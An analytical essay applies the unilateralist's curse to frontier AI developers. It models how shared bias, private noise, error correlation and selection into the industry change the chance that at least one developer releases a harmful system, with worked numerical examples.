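# Shared Bias and Private Noise in the Unilateralist's Curse among AI Developers

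## The unilateralist's curse and how it applies to AI developers

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take a harmful step too often when any one of them can take it alone. In the standard illustration, from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Each nation considers the question separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the aerosols. The average global temperature drops by almost one degree, which also affects the nineteen nations that declined.

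One nation may release the aerosols even if all twenty want what is best for the world and have tried honestly to work out whether the aerosols would help. The problem is that any one nation can act even if the other nineteen decide against it. If only one of the twenty nations, picked at random, had been able to release aerosols, there would have been a 19 in 20 chance that none were released.

Real cases follow the same pattern. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, which many other people could have done but had not. He expected little harm, but the rabbits became the country's most reviled pest. The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat is harder to judge. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and he initially decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind and confided in colleagues,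 which started the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether he did wrong, but their model describes the kind of estimation error he believed he had made.

### The model

N agents can each carry out an initiative. Its true value V is its net benefit to everyone, which is negative if the harm outweighs the gain. No agent knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus an error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The agents do not consult one another, and their errors are independent, so knowing how far off one agent is doesn't help predict how far off another is.

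To calculate probabilities, we need to know how large the errors tend to be. The usual measure is the standard deviation. When errors average zero, it is the square root of the average squared error, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that errors follow the normal curve, a symmetric bell shape in which small errors are common and large ones rare. About 68% of errors then fall within one standard deviation of the middle, and about 95% within two. About 16% lie more than one standard deviation above the middle, and these large optimistic errors are the ones that cause the harm.

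Take an initiative with V = −1, where the unit is one standard deviation of error. An agent will wrongly go ahead if its error is greater than +1, since only then does its estimate climb over zero. More generally the error has to exceed −V. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. Then:

- one agent holds back with probability F(−V);
- all N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, because the chances of independent events multiply;
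- at least one agent goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

For V = −1 and normal errors, F(1) is about 0.84, so a lone agent errs about 16% of the time, while a group of five produces at least one mistaken go-ahead about 58% of the time. Adding agents always raises this probability, unless errors are bounded and V is so low that even the largest possible error could not bring an agent's estimate up to zero. An endnote to *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives the short proof that F(−V) is below one and therefore shrinks towards zero when repeatedly multiplied by itself.

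If an initiative is good, with V = +1, the group misses out only when all five agents underestimate it enough to reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand tries. The rule "act if you think it worthwhile" therefore almost never makes the group miss a good project, but it quite often leads the group to carry out a bad one.

Honest errors that are as often too low as too high still make a group lean towards action, because the group never averages its members' estimates. Suppose five agents assess an initiative whose true value is −1 and arrive at −2.1, −1.6, −1.0, −0.5 and +0.2. The mean and the median are both −1.0, which is exactly right, but the initiative goes ahead because the agent at +0.2 acts. Had that agent estimated −0.1, nothing would have happened, however low the other four estimates were. The outcome depends only on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. With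 five independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the largest error averages about +1.16, so the highest estimate of an initiative worth −1 averages about +0.16, which is above zero and therefore enough for an agent to act.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result showing that the pooled judgment of independent, better-than-chance judges converges on the right answer as their number grows. As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate becomes less accurate.

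The unilateralist's curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner has probably paid too much. An overoptimistic bidder loses its own money, but a unilateralist is trying to serve the common good, and its mistake harms everyone.

### Who can go ahead with a dangerous AI system

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a reply to the 2016 paper, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument and asked where it matters in practice. He thought it often matters little, because institutions already catch the mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist largely to find such dangers. He expected the curse to matter where that protection is missing, as with small chances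 of extreme harm, weak regulation and new technology, and wrote that future artificial intelligence combined all three.

Very few organisations can build the most powerful AI systems, because training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers five of the top frontier developers, all American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates of their computing capacity at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of about 0.6 million Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million for OpenAI.

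The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies: the same five (with SpaceXAI under its older name, xAI), the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France. The institute started from a public leaderboard of model quality and evidence of continued investment, but it also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek although the firm had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. Nine therefore overstates the number of developers at the very front.

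Five may be too low a count of the developers who will soon have a given capability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best models with downloadable weights, led by a Z.ai model, six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) Several more developers may be able to reach a capability by next summer that five hold today, and each will make its own judgment about what to do with it. Five is a reasonable value of N for a decision at the frontier now, but N is larger when the question is whether anyone will release a given capability over the next two years.

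American developers, however, no longer decide entirely by themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and adds that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release. Requiring approval weakens the curse among American companies when they release models, but does less when they decide to train a system or use it in-house. It also applies only within the United States. Bostrom and colleagues noted that where no international law applies, deferring to national law only recreates the problem among nations, since the nation that thinks best of an initiative is the most likely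 to permit it.

### What "going ahead" means, and where risk comes in

For an AI developer, going ahead can mean training a new system or releasing an existing one, as long as the net value of doing so is in dispute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. People inside the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

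Some of these decisions are easier to undo than others. A company can switch off a model it hosts on its own computers, as the Fable 5 order shows, but nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. Bostrom and colleagues consider the curse more severe for irreversible steps, though even a step that is later reversed may do its harm before anyone notices.

A developer's estimate of net value has to combine a gain with a danger, and the danger is usually a small chance of something very bad. The mathematician Häggström (2025) introduces the weighing with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. He then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. In its simplest form the sum is

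estimate of net value = expected gain − (judged chance of disaster × size of the loss).

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 100, the step breaks even at a 1% chance of disaster. If the true chance is 2%, the true value is 1 − 2 = −1, as in the example above. The five estimates in that example, from −2.1 to +0.2, correspond to five developers who put the chance of disaster at 3.1%, 2.6%, 2.0%, 1.5% and 0.8%. The first four hold back. The fifth goes ahead, and it underestimates the chance of disaster by only 1.2 percentage points.

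A developer that overestimates value has therefore usually underestimated the risk, though overestimating the gain can have the same effect. Armstrong expected disagreement to be especially wide for rare disasters. There is little data on them, so each actor's conclusion depends heavily on the model it favours. The wider the spread of errors, the further the most optimistic estimate is from the true value.

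### Good motives, and the pressure that the model leaves out

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every agent cares only about the common good. This assumption strengthens their result, because the result then holds even among altruists, but it is an incomplete description of AI companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes intense commercial pressure on the leading companies to build ever more powerful systems, which risks a race to the bottom on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies the same danger in rivalry between the United States and China.

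Pressure and the curse call for different remedies. A developer under the curse goes ahead because it sincerely believes the value is positive, so better information might stop it. A developer under pressure may correctly estimate the value at −0.5 and still go ahead because it would lose customers or investors by waiting. In the model, its threshold for going ahead has fallen below zero. An endnote in the 2013 working paper similarly notes that self-interested agents can do harm either because their interests diverge from everyone else's or because they overestimate what they will gain.

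Competition also makes the model's assumption that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it less plausible. A company that thinks its own system is safer than a rival's, or that the rival will release regardless, faces a different decision from the one in the model.

By the summer of 2026, AI's leading figures increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI did endorse the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. A pause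 on those terms fits a case that Bostrom and colleagues also describe, in which a project needs everyone's participation, so any single member can spoil it and the outcome depends on the member who thinks least of the project.

### Two assumptions about errors

Even setting motives aside, the formula 1 − F(−V)^N rests on two assumptions about developers' errors. One is that the errors are independent, which allows the probabilities to be multiplied. If five developers rely on the same safety tests and published research, then when one underrates a danger the others probably do too, and the fifth developer adds little to the risk. If all five always made the same error, they would be no more likely to produce a harmful release than one developer. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in another endnote to the working paper that real agents are likely to have "non-independent information", and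 that allowing for it would take a far more complex model.

The other assumption is that errors centre on the truth, so that developers are too hopeful about as often, and by as much, as they are too fearful. Bostrom and colleagues note that optimism bias raises the risk of a harmful step, and that even a single agent may then go ahead with something strongly negative, but they add that "this is unrelated to the curse." With pessimism bias, the curse can occasionally help by offsetting too much caution, though they suspect such cases are rare.

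The remark about optimism is correct by definition, since the curse is the extra risk that comes from having many agents, and a biased developer would be dangerous even without rivals. But the probability of a harmful release depends on both the shared bias and the number of developers, because bias and random error add together in each developer's estimate. If the true value is −1, an unbiased developer has to overestimate it by a full unit before going ahead. If every developer already rates the system half a unit too high, the most optimistic of the five needs only another half unit of random error to go ahead.

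## Splitting an estimate into truth, shared bias and private noise

To keep the optimism that all developers share apart from the error that each adds by itself, write the estimate of developer i as

estimate of developer i = V + b + e_i

- V is the true value, as before, and is the same for every developer.
- b, the shared bias, is the part of the error that is the same for every developer in the group. A positive b means that they all overrate the system.
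- e_i, the private noise, is the part of the error peculiar to developer i. It averages zero and has no connection with b or with the other developers' noise.

The five estimates in the earlier example averaged −1, the true value, so the shared bias b was 0 and the private noises were −1.1, −0.6, 0, +0.5 and +1.2. With a shared bias of 0.6, the same five developers would estimate −1.5, −1.0, −0.4, +0.1 and +0.8, so two of them would go ahead instead of one.

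An outsider who saw only these new estimates could work out how far each lies from their average of −0.4, but not whether the truth was −0.4, or was −1 and everyone was 0.6 too hopeful. Private noise makes the estimates disagree, but shared bias shifts them all by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't reveal it. To measure b, somebody has to find out the true value or use similar questions whose answers are already known.

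*Bias, Information, Noise* applies a related split to forecasting, separating bias, noise and the amount of valid information that forecasters extract from the world. It draws on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community.

### A fixed offset or a random draw

There are two ways to treat b. The simpler is to make it a fixed number, such as +0.5. This suits a lasting tendency, for example if developers always give too little weight to dangers that have never occurred. It also suits hypothetical questions about a single decision, such as how likely a release is if all five developers overrate the system by half a unit.

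An analyst can instead treat b as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ_b. Each decision has a new draw, which all developers share. This suits errors whose direction nobody can predict. For example, a flawed safety test might make one model look safer than it is and the next look more dangerous, but for each model it would mislead everyone who relied on it in the same direction. For a single decision, b has one actual value, and the distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty about it. The analyst can also combine the two approaches, with a lasting offset and a random part that varies around it.

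If b is random, the share of the error that developers have in common is the error correlation:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²)

Here σ_e is the standard deviation of the private noise. The formula uses variances (squared standard deviations) because the variances of independent errors add up and their standard deviations do not. The ratio is also the ordinary correlation between two developers' errors, since b is the only part those errors share.

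In the running example, the total error has a standard deviation of 1. If ρ = 0.5, the shared and private parts each have a standard deviation of about 0.71. If ρ = 0.2, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 0.45 and the private part about 0.89. Whatever the value of ρ, a lone developer faced with V = −1 errs about 16% of the time, because the standard deviation of its total error is still 1. Estimating ρ therefore requires comparing several developers on the same questions, since one developer's track record contains no information about it.

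A fixed offset does not affect the error correlation ρ, because a constant has no variance. If five developers each overrate a system by 0.5 and their remaining errors are independent, ρ is zero even though they share a serious bias. A full description therefore needs both ρ and the average of b.

### The group decides what counts as shared

An error that all American developers make, and no others, is shared among American developers but private to them when developers worldwide are considered. Suppose that the total error variance of 1 has three parts: 0.3 common to all developers, 0.3 common to developers in the same country, and 0.4 specific to each developer. The correlation between two American developers' errors is then 0.6, while the correlation between an American and a Chinese developer's errors is 0.3. A group of five American and five Chinese developers has 20 same-country pairs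 and 25 mixed pairs, so its average correlation is about 0.43.

Fixed offsets behave the same way. If five American developers overrate a system by 0.5 and five Chinese developers underrate it by 0.5, each national group has a clear bias, but the ten together have none. The two biases become part of the disagreement within the larger group.

The national part consists of two errors, one for each country and each shared by five developers, rather than ten separate errors. A value of ρ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which developers it covers, and a single average for a mixed group doesn't show that developers from the same country share an error.

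### Where shared errors come from

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models why experts' judgments resemble one another. It builds on Robert Winkler's 1981 observation that experts often have similar training and experience, see the same data and use similar tools. In the model, each judge sees the same cues, which are pieces of information such as medical test results, and forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of them, with some random noise. For an AI developer, the cues might be benchmark scores, an outside tester's report and the record of earlier models.

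Five factors then determine how closely two judges' opinions correlate.

| Factor | What it measures | Effect on the correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between cues | How far the pieces of information point the same way | Raises it |
| Number of cues | How much information is available | Raises it |
| Similarity of weights | Whether the judges stress the same cues | Raises it |
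| Unevenness of weights | Whether a judge leans on a few cues or uses all of them equally | Lowers it |
| Unreliability | The size of a judge's random noise relative to the signal | Lowers it |

For two judges who are equally reliable and weight the cues equally unevenly, the formula is

correlation = [r + (1 − r)(1/m + (m − 1)ws²)] / {[r + (1 − r)(1/m + (m − 1)s²)] × (1 + δ)}

where r is the correlation between cues, m the number of cues, w the correlation between the judges' weights, s² the variance of those weights and δ the ratio of noise to signal.

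The correlation between cues matters most. Broomell and Budescu compared how fast the result changes as each factor changes, and found that this correlation had more influence than the weights over most of the possible range, especially when there were many cues. If two developers each rely on a single, different safety test, the formula reduces to r / (1 + δ). When the correlation between the tests, r, is 0.8 and the ratio of noise to signal, δ, is one ninth, the developers' opinions correlate at 0.72. The developers have no test in common, but tests that miss the same dangerous behaviour will mislead them both.

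With more cues, the weights matter even less. Suppose two judges use eight cues, with weights proportional to each cue's rank in importance and the same level of noise. If their weights are unrelated, raising the correlation between cues from 0 to 0.5 raises the correlation between the judges from 0.71 to 0.87. Then giving them identical weights raises it only to 0.90. Developers who disagree about which evidence matters most may therefore still reach much the same conclusion.

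Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated players' worth from selected statistics without seeing their names. The experts worked in four groups, each with a different set of statistics. The model correctly ranked the groups by agreement and came within 0.08 of each group's average correlation between experts' estimates. Agreement was highest (0.88) in the group whose statistics were most closely related (r = 0.74) and lowest (0.61) in the group whose statistics were least related (r = 0.27). But the group with r = 0.49 agreed more than the one with r = 0.61, so the other factors also affect agreement. The test was small, and the researchers chose all the evidence.

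These figures measure agreement between opinions, and ρ measures agreement between errors. Two perfect judges would agree completely and share no error. Studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 between economic forecasts, but some of that agreement exists because both parties are tracking the same truth. For two equally accurate judges, their method of removing the truth's contribution comes down to

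error correlation = (a − v²) / (1 − v²)

where a is the correlation between the judges and v the correlation of each judge with the truth. If a = 0.75 and v = 0.66, which was the average accuracy of the baseball experts, the error correlation is about 0.56. Broomell and Budescu conclude that accuracy alone explains little of the high agreement among experts.

People who rely on experts seldom make this correction. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three experiments in which decision makers felt more confident when their advisers agreed, but their confidence did not change with how much the advisers' cues overlapped. A government that hears the same reassurance from five developers may likewise treat it as five independent findings.

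The model assumes that judges are unbiased on average, so it accounts for random shared error but not fixed shared error. Common habits of thought could produce the fixed kind. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*, review several that AI developers may have. People judge events more likely when examples come easily to mind, and since nobody can remember a human extinction, developers may underrate the chance of one. A team may also deal with a product's obvious harms before launch but set no goals broad enough to catch the rest. People also tend to give too little weight to base rates, such as how often similar projects have succeeded. These same habits can also raise estimates of risk, since frequent headlines about doom make it easier to imagine. Davies and Roy-Stang mostly extrapolate from general psychology and propose experiments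 to test whether their predictions hold for AI, so their review is better evidence that developers could share a bias than of its size or direction.

AI models may be a newer source of shared error, because developers can use them to help judge risks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the forecasting biases of language models and those people showed before ChatGPT existed. A developer who consults such a model may find its own mistake repeated by a source that seems authoritative. It would not help much for each developer to consult a different model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found, across many models, that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

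### How selection turns private noise into shared bias

Even if people's errors about AI were entirely independent, developers could still share a bias, because people's views of AI influence whether they become developers. Bostrom and colleagues touch on this in discussing who should vote on a disputed initiative. Some agents cannot undertake it only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped building the capacity to do it. Limiting the vote to agents who can undertake the initiative excludes these sceptics and so favours people who think well of it.

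The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Imagine a large pool of potential developers considering a technology whose true value is −1. Their errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the pool has no shared bias at all. Those whose estimate is positive become developers, and the rest do something else. A positive estimate requires an error above +1, which about 16% of the pool have. The average error of these entrants is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the area beyond it:

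average error of entrants = 0.24197 / 0.15866 = 1.525, or about 1.53.

For a cut-off c and an average error λ, the variance of the entrants' errors is 1 + cλ − λ². With c = 1 and λ = 1.525, this is 1 + 1.525 − 1.525² = 0.199, so the standard deviation is only 0.45. The average entrant estimates the technology's value at +0.53. Those who stayed out have an average error of −0.29, and because they outnumber the entrants, this exactly offsets the entrants' optimism.

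Within the pool, all of the error was private noise. Among the entrants, b is 1.53 and the private noise that remains is less than half its former size. Nobody has influenced anybody else or used the same evidence. The effect also depends on how good the technology really is:

| True value | Share of the pool that enters | Entrants' average error | Spread of entrants' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | +0.29 | 0.79 |
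| 0 | 50% | +0.80 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 16% | +1.53 | 0.45 |
| −2 | 2% | +2.37 | 0.34 |

The worse a technology is, the more its developers overrate it and the more closely they agree with one another, so their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Caution among potential developers hardly reduces the entrants' average overestimate. If potential developers underrate the technology by 0.5 on average, only about 7% enter when V = −1, but those entrants still overrate it by 1.44 on average, because only developers who overrate it by more than 1 enter. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia found a similar effect in simulations where people decided whether to start a business based on an imperfect estimate of their own skill. In markets where few could succeed, most entrants overestimated their skill even if the population as a whole underestimated it. In the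 easiest market, though, entrants from such a population also underestimated their skill. Hogarth and Karelaia warn that a survey showing overconfidence among active entrepreneurs does not prove that people who consider starting a business are generally overconfident. By the same reasoning, optimism among AI developers would not show that people who think hard about AI tend to be optimistic.

It is harder to say how much of the entrants' bias carries over to later decisions, because deciding whether to found an AI company is different from deciding whether to release a particular model years later. If a developer's errors on the two questions correlate at 0.5, its average error on the second is half of 1.53, or about 0.76, and the spread among developers rises back to 0.89. If the errors are unrelated, no bias carries over. Selection therefore matters most when developers base each new judgment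 on a general attitude to AI risk that they formed early and seldom revise.

The calculation also assumes that developers enter because they think the technology is beneficial. Some may think it is harmful but expect others to build it anyway, and hope to do so more safely. Others may enter for the money. These developers need not be optimists, so the more of them there are, the less shared bias selection creates.

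Selection also happens inside each company, when the developer chooses among plans. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that someone who picks the action they think most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. This happens even if people reason perfectly, as long as they start from different beliefs. It also leads them to credit successes to their own choices and blame failures on outside causes, which would make the error harder to correct.

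*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) reports a similar result for a single decision maker with unbiased estimates. In its simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. If five developers each choose the most promising of three safety plans under the same conditions, each will overrate its own plan by 0.85 on average, even if the plans have nothing in common. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, and this still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

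The available track record can also mislead developers. *Investment strategy and selection bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors who judge a new project by the average return of past projects that looked the same to them. They see only projects that somebody carried out, and each of those had looked good to the investor who chose it. If better-looking projects tend to earn more, the investors become too optimistic and invest too much. AI developers who judge a new release by the record of earlier releases face a similar problem, because systems that their makers considered too dangerous to release left no public record of harm. All developers consult much the same record, so they would largely share the resulting error.

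### Disagreement that is not error

Developers can also disagree without any of them being wrong about the facts. In the earlier calculation of gain against risk, two developers may agree that the gain is 1 and the chance of disaster 1%. If one sets the loss at 100 and the other, who gives more weight to future generations, sets it at 500, their results are 0 and −4. Better measurement of the risk would not resolve this disagreement. One way to separate errors from values is to ask how much of a disagreement would remain if both developers learned the true chances of every outcome. The remaining part would be a difference in values, and the rest would have been due to error.

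Differences in values are a deeper problem for the model than differences in estimates, because V is supposed to be the same for everyone. To keep using the formula, an analyst has to choose a standard, such as the interests of everyone affected, and measure all the estimates against it. A developer that cares less about some of those people will then seem to be making an error, although it has made none by its own standard.

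Developers may also differ in how much risk they accept, so that they have the same estimate but different go-ahead lines. If developer i goes ahead whenever its estimate exceeds a line t_i, lowering everyone's line from 0 to −0.5 produces exactly as many releases as giving everyone an extra shared bias of +0.5. We cannot tell the two apart from a record of who released what. Competition can lower the line. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts competition between developers as a separate risk because it makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. On average, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6%.

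Developers' stated motives may not reveal whether a decision reflects self-interest or an honest judgment about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, some of which presumably reflect national interests and others honest differences about the common good. Governments often defend both kinds by appealing to the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution against Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. A company that releases a model under commercial pressure can similarly say, and may believe, that the release benefits the world.

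Finally, the developers' systems may differ. One model may be less dangerous to release because it is less capable of causing harm or has better safeguards. The true value then becomes V + v_i, where v_i is the amount by which developer i's system is better or worse than the average. An analyst who ignores v_i will mistake real differences for private noise. Suppose the shared error variance is 0.4 and the estimates have a variance of 0.6 around their average. If all of that variation is noise, ρ is 0.4, but if a third of it reflects real differences between the systems, the noise variance falls to 0.4 and ρ rises to 0.5. Asking every developer about the same system removes this problem, though a developer will usually know its own system far better than a rival's.

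## Computing the chance that at least one developer goes ahead

Developers who share an error do not hold back independently, so we can no longer multiply their separate chances of holding back. But for a given value of the shared bias b, only the private noises vary, and those are independent. We therefore fix b first and account for any uncertainty about it at the end.

1. Pick a value of b. Developer i goes ahead if its private noise e_i is greater than −V − b.
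2. Compute the chance that at least one of the N developers does so: P(b) = 1 − Φ((−V − b)/σ_e)^N. Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 1 is no larger than x.
3. If b is a fixed number, stop there. If b is random, average P(b) over its possible values, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose V = −1, σ_e = 1, there are five developers, and b is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5. Step 2 gives 84.2% for b = +0.5 and 29.2% for b = −0.5, so the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is their average, 56.7%. If b follows a normal distribution, the average becomes an integral, which a spreadsheet can approximate using about two dozen values of b.

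Using the average bias in step 2 saves work but gives the wrong answer. If shared bias and private noise each have a standard deviation of 0.71 and b averages zero, the correct chance is 41.4%, but setting b = 0 gives 33.6%. The second figure is too low because optimistic draws of b raise the chance by more than pessimistic draws lower it.

Credit analysts use the same method to work out how many borrowers may default together, where a borrower defaulting corresponds to a developer going ahead. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, describes the standard model, in which each borrower's position depends on a factor common to all borrowers and a factor specific to that borrower. Given the common factor, borrowers default independently, and averaging over the common factor gives the odds for the whole portfolio.

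Each percentage below is the chance that at least one developer releases a system given that it is harmful by a stated margin, not the chance that AI development as a whole ends badly. If one disputed system in ten had a true value of −1 and the rest were beneficial, five unbiased, independent developers would produce a harmful release in about 6% of disputes, because the 58% chance of release applies only to the harmful systems.

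### Private noise alone

With no shared bias and σ_e = 1, a system worth −1 gives these results:

| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | −1.00 |
| 2 | 29.2% | −0.44 |
| 4 | 49.9% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | +0.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | +0.87 |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the chance as passing 50% at four agents, but it falls just short.

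The last column comes from the formula

expected highest estimate = V + b + σ_e · m_N

where m_N is the average of the largest of N independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two developers, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. As *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* notes, no general formula for this average exists unless N is small, so analysts compute it numerically or look it up.

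The expected highest estimate shows how far the most optimistic developer tends to err, but it can't replace the probability of a release. With four developers, the expected highest estimate is already slightly positive, even though that probability is still below one half. This is because the highest estimate has a longer tail above its average than below, and the few very high values in that tail pull the average up.

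Each additional developer adds less to the risk than the one before. For large N, the largest error grows roughly like √(2 ln N), a classical result that *Equilibrium in a large Lotka-Volterra system with pairwise correlated interactions* (2022) uses in a model of ecosystems. Going from 20 developers to 100 raises m_N only from 1.87 to 2.51. This slow growth offers little protection when the true value is −1, which is too close to the threshold for going ahead, but a system worth −4 would be unlikely to be released even with a hundred developers, if their errors are normal.

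Reducing the noise is far more effective than reducing the number of developers. If σ_e falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead drops from 57.8% to 10.9%. Reducing the number of developers can't match that, since even a single developer with the original noise errs 15.9% of the time. Halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the safety margin, because the formula depends only on the ratio between them. For example, with σ_e = 1, at least one of five developers would also release a system worth −2 about 10.9% of the time.

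### Adding a shared bias

Suppose σ_e stays at 1 and all five developers share a fixed bias b. The chance that at least one releases a system worth −1 is 57.8% without bias, rises to 84.2% with b = +0.5, and falls to 29.2% with b = −0.5. Only the sum of V and b enters the formula, so the developers treat this system as unbiased developers would treat one worth −0.5 in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

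With a shared optimism of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five developers goes ahead is 84.2%. Without bias, it would take between ten and eleven developers to reach that chance, so the optimism has about the same effect as doubling the size of the group. With a shared pessimism of 0.5, the chance for five developers is about the same as for two unbiased ones.

Bias also changes how much the number of developers matters. A lone developer with b = +0.5 goes ahead 30.9% of the time, compared with 15.9% when there is no bias. Going from one developer to five then raises the chance that at least one goes ahead by 53 percentage points, compared with 42 without bias. With moderate shared optimism, a smaller private error is enough to make a developer go ahead, and five developers have five chances to make one that large. If the bias were very large, a lone developer would almost always go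 ahead, so the other four could add little.

### When the curse offsets shared pessimism

If developers share a pessimistic bias, having several of them can improve decisions. Suppose five developers all underrate every system by 1.16. The highest of their five private noises averages +1.16, so the most optimistic estimate is right on average. The group then releases about 7% of systems worth −1 and misses about 6% of systems worth +1. A lone developer with the same bias would release fewer than 2% of the harmful systems but reject 56% of the good ones.

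Bostrom and colleagues use this possibility to answer the objection that a rule against acting alone might have done harm in the past, since many advances came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They reply that other forces, such as scholars deferring too readily to authority, may have held people back too much. In that case, the curse would have moved the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. In their 2013 working paper, they also warn that removing the curse could make matters worse where such forces still hold people back. They compare this to replacing one worn-out shoe of a pair with a good boot.

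*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that those forces still operate. It lists reflexive conformity, loyalty to friends and factions, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Several readers objected in the comments that newer technologies can do global and irreversible damage, so history may be a poor guide.

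The essay's case is weaker for AI developers than for whistleblowers or heretics. Most of the pressures on its list restrain a person who defies a group, whereas a company that releases a new model usually gains customers and investors. According to the essay, some fields, such as weapons technology, do call for particular caution, but altruists acting alone are a minor problem there because the potential harms are widely understood. In AI, the size of the harm is disputed. Selection into the industry also makes shared pessimism less likely.

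The offset is also exact for only one group size. With the same pessimism of 1.16, a group of twenty developers would release about 27% of systems worth −1, and larger groups would release more.

### Turning private noise into shared bias

So far the shared bias has come on top of unchanged private noise. A different question is what happens if the total error stays the same size but more of it is common to all developers. This is what a higher error correlation ρ (the shared fraction of the error variance) means when the total standard deviation is held at 1. For a system worth −1 and a shared bias that averages zero, the chance of a release is:

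| Error correlation ρ | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.2 | 51.1% | 85.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.9 | 25.8% | 33.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Correlated errors make a release less likely because the developers' mistakes overlap. Out of 1,000 systems each worth −1, each developer wrongly approves about 159 whatever ρ is, so five developers make about 793 mistaken approvals in total. If their errors are independent, those approvals are spread over 578 different systems. At ρ = 0.5 they fall on only 414, because several developers often approve the same system. At ρ = 1 all five approve the same 159. One approval is enough for a release, so further approvals of the same system don't lead to more releases.

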